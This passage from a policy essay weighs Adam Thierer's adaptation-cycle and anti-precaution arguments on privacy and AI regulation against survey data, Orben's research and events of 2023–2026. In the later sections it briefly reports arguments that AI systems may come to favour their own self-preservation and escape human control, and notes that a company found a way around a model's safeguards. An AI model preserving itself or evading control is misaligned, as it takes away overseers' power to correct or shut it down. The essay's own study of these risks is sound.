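Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) suggested in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* that people go on using services that collect their data because they have given up, whereas marketers usually infer that they consider it a fair trade. Between February and March 2015, Princeton Survey Research Associates telephoned 1,506 American adults who used the internet. The researchers counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. These two statements were placed among others in random order. By this measure, 58 percent were resigned.

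Few respondents thought the exchange was fair. Only 4 percent agreed with all three of the tradeoffs that Turow and colleagues described, and support was 21 percent on a looser measure that averaged the three answers. Yet 43 percent said they would let their supermarket record their grocery purchases for discounts. Acceptance fell to 33 percent if the store would work out whether they usually bought low-fat foods, and to 19 percent if it would infer their racial or ethnic background.

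A second survey, of 2,014 respondents, followed in August and September 2022. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) reported in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* that 74 percent of respondents were resigned.

| Share of respondents who | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| want control over what marketers learn about them | 84% | 91% |
| say they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| agree with both statements ("resigned") | 58% | 74% |
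| reject secret data collection in return for a discount | 91% | 88% |
| reject monitoring in return for a store's Wi-Fi | 71% | 68% |
| reject a store's profiling them to improve its service | 55% | 61% |
| would give a supermarket data for discounts | 43% | 47% |

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents the change from 58 to 74 percent as a large increase in resignation. Some of the increase may come from the change in method, since the first survey was entirely by telephone and all but 95 people took the second on the web. The wording of the second statement also changed, from "I've come to accept" to "I have come to believe" that I have little control, and someone can believe this without accepting it. Facebook funded the 2022 survey with an unrestricted grant, though the results seem unfavorable to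 the company.

The three rows on tradeoffs are more relevant to the adaptation cycle. If assimilation meant that people came to approve of data collection, their objections should have weakened over seven years of constant exposure. Two of the figures moved three points toward weaker objections, and one moved six points toward stronger ones. The change of method affects these comparisons too, but they do not suggest growing approval. The broader worry about personal data has also persisted. In a Pew Research Center survey of February 2026, 71 percent of American adults expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent expected it to make their information more secure.

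The surveys are much weaker evidence of why people hand over their data. In 2015, 57 percent of those who accepted the supermarket deal were resigned, about the same as the 58 percent in the whole sample. Turow and colleagues report a correlation of almost exactly zero between resignation and acceptance, compared with 0.56 between belief in tradeoffs and acceptance. The 2015 data therefore show that resignation is common, but not that it causes people to give up their information. In 2022, 81 percent of those who accepted were resigned, compared with 74 percent of the whole sample, which is a modest link.

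Thierer can reasonably reply that a person can be resigned to a practice and still think the service is worth having, which is how he describes his own position, and that what people do may reveal more than what they tell a pollster. But a choice reveals a preference only if the person understands it and has a practical alternative. In a 2022 survey, 77 percent of respondents correctly answered no more than nine of 17 true-or-false questions about data practices. And when Apple began in 2021 to require apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and sites, most of the users who saw the question refused. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about ten billion dollars in 2022. Once refusing took only one tap, many people who had seemed to accept tracking turned it down. However, a company rather than a government gave them that choice, so the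 episode also supports Thierer's view that markets can correct such problems.

### Orben's cycle and the problem of late answers

The psychologist Amy Orben agrees with Thierer that panics recur but draws a different lesson. Her paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because no theory carries over from the last technology. Before they can settle anything, a newer technology arrives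 and the cycle begins again.

She writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases, and that concern moved to the next technology instead. This supports one of Thierer's 2013 guesses about why panics end, that new fears push out old ones. It gives less support to the idea that people resolved the problem by adapting, although she does say that the older technology had by then become an uneventful part of everyday life.

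Orben also shares some of Thierer's doubts about precaution. She calls the strict form of the precautionary principle an extreme solution that could hold back useful technology and tends to overlook benefits. But she takes seriously an argument from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge wrote that by the time a technology's bad effects are visible, society and other technologies have adjusted to it, and changing it has become difficult, expensive and slow. Thierer treats people's ability to adjust as a reason to wait, whereas Collingridge saw that adjustment as the problem with waiting.

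She proposes getting usable evidence to policymakers sooner. Researchers should study particular uses of a technology and particular groups of people, instead of asking what "screen time" does to "children", and should report the size of an effect and the period over which they measured it. They should also share their data and build on work about older media. For policy, she raises Collingridge's idea of a "science court", in which experts would recommend measures before the field had reached a consensus. Other researchers would monitor the results so that officials could correct mistakes.

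Thierer could draw a good reply from the history Orben recounts. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work was instrumental in getting laws passed to restrict them. Later scholars criticized his methods, and adolescent aggression remained a problem. A science court in 1954 might well have believed him. Orben's safeguard is the monitoring, which would subject regulations to the same trial and error that Thierer wants for inventions. It would work only if legislators were willing to repeal failed rules.

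## The cycle applied to artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell 2017), a Mercatus paper published five years before ChatGPT came out, relies on the adaptation cycle more than Thierer's other main writings on AI. Thierer and his coauthors wrote that technological progress "has always met resistance and hesitation" and that people would "once again muddle through and prevail". They thought society would eventually get used to a changed labor market.

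Their historical cases are mostly about jobs. In the late 1400s a monk named Johannes Trithemius complained that printing threatened the monastic way of life, and scribes did lose their work. Most Americans once worked on farms, and fewer than 3 percent do now. In July 1963 the cover of *Life* wrongly called automation a "point of no return for everybody".

The paper discusses losses more openly than Thierer's 2014 book does. It cites James Bessen of Boston University, who found that decades may pass before ordinary workers share in the benefits of a major technology. The three authors discuss a larger Earned Income Tax Credit (a federal subsidy for low-paid workers), a version of trade adjustment assistance for people who lose their jobs to machines, and a basic income. They support automation as long as the losers are "appropriately compensated". With this condition, they answer the question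 that the 2014 book left open, whether the gains are worth the losses, but only a legislature can provide the compensation.

They also expected most AI to stay "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The mistake weakens the comparison with looms and printing presses. Those machines each took over one kind of task, and displaced workers could move into other kinds, but general AI may not leave them that option.

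### From technopanic to moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted an indefinite shutdown, enforced by airstrikes on data centers if necessary. Thierer replied in *On “Pausing” AI* (2023), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, that this technopanic seemed to be growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years. He also inflated a threat himself when he wrote that Yudkowsky had proposed being open to the use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had asked in his essay that nuclear powers accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

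The post argues against precaution and does not set out the cycle. Thierer quotes an essay he wrote with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole, which says that new AI applications will take years to pass through development, deployment and adoption, and that in the meantime civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts can deal with "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". He had come closer to the cycle in September 2022, when he quoted the economist Carlota Perez as saying that the changes a technological revolution makes possible "are not easily assimilated" and provoke intense resistance. But he used the quotation to warn free-market analysts of a long fight, not to predict how it would end.

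*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a 2024 Abundance Institute primer by Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, returns to Thierer's earlier work on panics. They grant that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. The signs of a technopanic they list include religious language about end times, repeated references to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls and silence about trade-offs. Like the fear cycle, these signs cannot show whether an alarm is justified.

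Also in 2024, Thierer asked Congress, in a proposal for the R Street Institute, for a "learning period" moratorium on new AI rules. It would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, any licensing scheme and open-ended liability for algorithms, and would override state rules that interfered with a national market. States would keep some of their traditional authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer wanted to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give policymakers time to learn which problems deserved regulation. He does not mention the adaptation cycle, but a moratorium would also give people time to move from resistance to assimilation.

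The learning is the least developed part of the plan. Thierer asked agencies to review whether existing rules already overregulated AI and how government could use it. He did not ask anyone to keep a record of harms. He set no length for the moratorium and named no finding that would end it. In his two main precedents, the learning period did not lead to the rules that Congress had put off. Congress made the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 permanent in 2016, and the limits it adopted in 2004 on regulating commercial human spaceflight run until 2028.

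Thierer accepts a good deal of oversight. The examples he gave in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) were the law on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product recalls, lawsuits and rules for particular sectors. In 2024 he had also accepted existing national security law, transparency measures and new rules to fill gaps. He wants officials to regulate what AI systems do rather than the inputs used to build them. At a minimum, he wrote, a moratorium should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced systems. His example was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans.

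In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of Thierer's proposal in its budget bill, H.R. 1. This moratorium on AI laws was narrower than his proposal because it bound only state and local governments, and more definite because it would last ten years. Thierer supported it, and R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* credits him with proposing the idea the year before. An essay in Lawfare objected that the ban would apply "even in the absence of any federal standards". In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer pointed out that states could still pass rules that did not single out AI.

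On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and by spring 2026 the White House was calling on Congress for a single national framework. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, released a 291-page draft in March, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). Thierer criticized her draft. Congress has not adopted his learning period, and the day after the November midterm elections he wrote that the new Democratic Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive AI legislation and that states would keep adding laws about chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing.

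### Jobs, Anthropic's models and the superintelligence bill

In *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, an article of 30 July 2026 that the R Street Institute republished from the British site CapX, Thierer argues from failed forecasts and does not mention the stages of the cycle. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are still in great demand. The same year, Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half of all warehousing jobs within a decade, leaving about 450,000 jobs. The industry now employs about 1.8 million people.

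These forecasts were badly wrong, and they justify distrust of anyone who predicts a date for mass unemployment. But Thierer picked forecasts that had failed, and most of them concerned the much weaker systems of the 2010s. His best recent evidence is a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, whose data end in 2024. It found that exposure to AI does not translate mechanically into job losses, "at least in the short run".

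His advice has also changed. In 2017 he and his coauthors considered several ways to compensate displaced workers. In 2026 he warns against every "Big Plan" for the labor market and tells policymakers to remove barriers to economic dynamism. He quotes the economist Stephen Lewarne, who says that a government preparing for the wrong shock makes it harder for people to adapt. The warning is fair when applied to retraining people for jobs that may not exist, but a tax credit for low-paid workers helps them whatever the cause of their low pay.

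In June 2026, Thierer objected to the arbitrary use of government power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls, apparently because Amazon had found a narrow way around their safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no way to check citizenship, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Two days later, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that unexplained use of this power would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), which R Street reposted from *The Hill*.

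They were right that companies cannot plan around unexplained orders. But export control is existing law, and Thierer had argued for years that existing law was enough. The episode shows that old statutes can give officials more discretion over AI than a new one might. Under a licensing law with published criteria, Anthropic would have known what it had to do, but his moratorium would forbid licensing.

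*The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), the September article Thierer wrote with his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman, is also a case against precaution. It responds to a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Thierer and Thielman object to the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years, new cabinet department and "indeterminate" pause. They cite a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032 as a sign of what the country could lose. They also argue that a pause would contradict Sanders's plan to fund public programs from AI companies' profits, because it would shrink those profits.

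The bill is easiest to attack on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale might qualify, which doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of the word. The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A bill limited to these systems would be much harder to criticize as an attempt to control all computing.

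### Irreversibility, speed and autonomy

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, makes the argument from irreversible harm. In a passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as an example of extreme rhetoric, he says that a superintelligence could drive humanity extinct because it "turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Society could not adapt to extinction by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

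Thierer has given two answers. In July 2022 he wrote that the vast majority of experts considered claims about superintelligence "wildly overplayed", and that machines would not gain human-equivalent knowledge any time soon, if ever. Four years of progress have made this answer much weaker. His second answer is that a worldwide ban could be dangerous too, since enforcing it might require mass surveillance and military force. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's plan, but it doesn't apply to a measure like SB 1047, which relied on safety plans and state lawyers.

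In *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, starts from nearly the same statistic as Thierer, that about 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but adds that frontier AI may greatly speed up the change. He considers three views of the future of work and concludes that governments should start acting now without knowing which is correct. Thierer had already argued in 2023 that adoption takes years. This is probably true of hospitals and courts, but by his own 2017 account workers may need decades to adjust, so even slow adoption could be too fast for them.

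The third objection is that people adapt to tools that stay the same, but an AI system that pursues goals may change while they are adapting to it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among AI systems will favor those that preserve themselves, and that people have incentives to give more power to systems they cannot reliably control. In 2022 Thierer quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that fears of runaway AI "aren't even remotely well grounded". By September 2026, Axios was reporting that technology companies admitted they might not be able to control their models.

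Thierer's better answer is the recall power he lists among existing remedies. Anthropic withdrew two models at once in June, which shows that a company can still switch off a system that runs on computers it controls. A company cannot switch off an open-source model that thousands of people have downloaded, and open-source developers are among those his moratorium is meant to protect.

### An illustrative calculation

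The exceptions determine how much a good record of adaptation should reassure a government. Suppose, for illustration, that people adapt safely to 95 of 100 new technologies, and that nobody can tell in advance which five will go wrong. Restricting all 100 early gives up one unit of benefit from each of the 95 good ones and prevents the five losses. Waiting keeps the benefits of the 95 but leaves society with whatever part of the five losses it cannot repair.

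| The five losses | Share repaired later | Cost of waiting | Cost of restricting | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units each | 80% | 5 × 4 = 20 | 95 | Waiting |
| 20 units each | None | 5 × 20 = 100 | 95 | Restricting, narrowly |
| Four of 20 units, one of 10,000 | 80% of the four, none of the large one | 4 × 4 + 10,000 = 10,016 | 95 | Restricting |

The success rate is 95 percent in every row, but the right policy differs between rows. Thierer would object, as he does in his complaint about threat inflation, that anyone can win this argument by choosing a big enough number. So suppose the 10,000-unit loss is only a possibility, and that otherwise the fifth loss is the same size as the other four in the last row. The expected loss from waiting is then 20 units plus 9,996 times the probability of the disaster, and the two policies break even at a probability of about 0.75 percent.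 The dispute is then about whether the real probability is above or below a threshold like this one, and the history of cameras and caller ID provides little evidence about that.

Restricting everything is also crude. If officials can identify the one technology that might cause the large loss, they can restrict only that. Thierer accepts this for uranium because the worst outcome would be so bad. Uranium rules also control an input, the kind of rule he rejects for AI. He could defend the difference by arguing that uranium has few uses and is hard to copy, while computing has millions of uses and anyone can copy software. That would be a good argument about which controls are practical, but it would not show that AI is safe enough to leave unrestricted until harm appears.

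### Use and alarm in 2026

The stages of the cycle have not arrived in order. OpenAI (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. AP-NORC (October 2026) published a poll of Americans titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The user count is worldwide and the poll is national, so they describe different populations, but a product with over a billion regular users is well past initial resistance.

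Organized opposition to AI has grown along with its use. By Thierer's count, state and federal legislators introduced 743 AI bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. By September 2026, a senator wanted to ban the most advanced systems. This sequence looks less like Thierer's cycle, which begins with resistance, than like Castro and McQuinn's privacy panic cycle, which begins with trust and then moves to rising panic.

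Thierer could say that the stages overlap, and that people who use chatbots every week are adapting, whatever they tell a pollster. Most of them probably are, but someone can be used to a chatbot and still think the companies are moving too fast, and more practice may never change that opinion. Surveys on resignation to data collection suggest that heavy use doesn't show approval either. If alarm can come before, during or after adaptation, a government can't tell from the level of alarm how far the cycle has progressed, so the cycle also loses most of its value as a forecast.

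Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) share some of Thierer's premises in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' abilities, which supports his point about slow adoption. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. But they expect the models to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

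Kapoor and colleagues differ from Thierer mainly over what government should do while society adapts to AI. Thierer expects people to become resilient largely through experience, with help from education and transparency, and most of the reforms he proposes remove rules or prevent new ones. Kapoor and colleagues oppose defending the status quo and urge institutional reform. If organizations do change slowly, governments have some years to prepare. The ten-year moratorium that Thierer supported would have kept states from writing AI-specific rules during those years, whether or not Congress had written any of its own.
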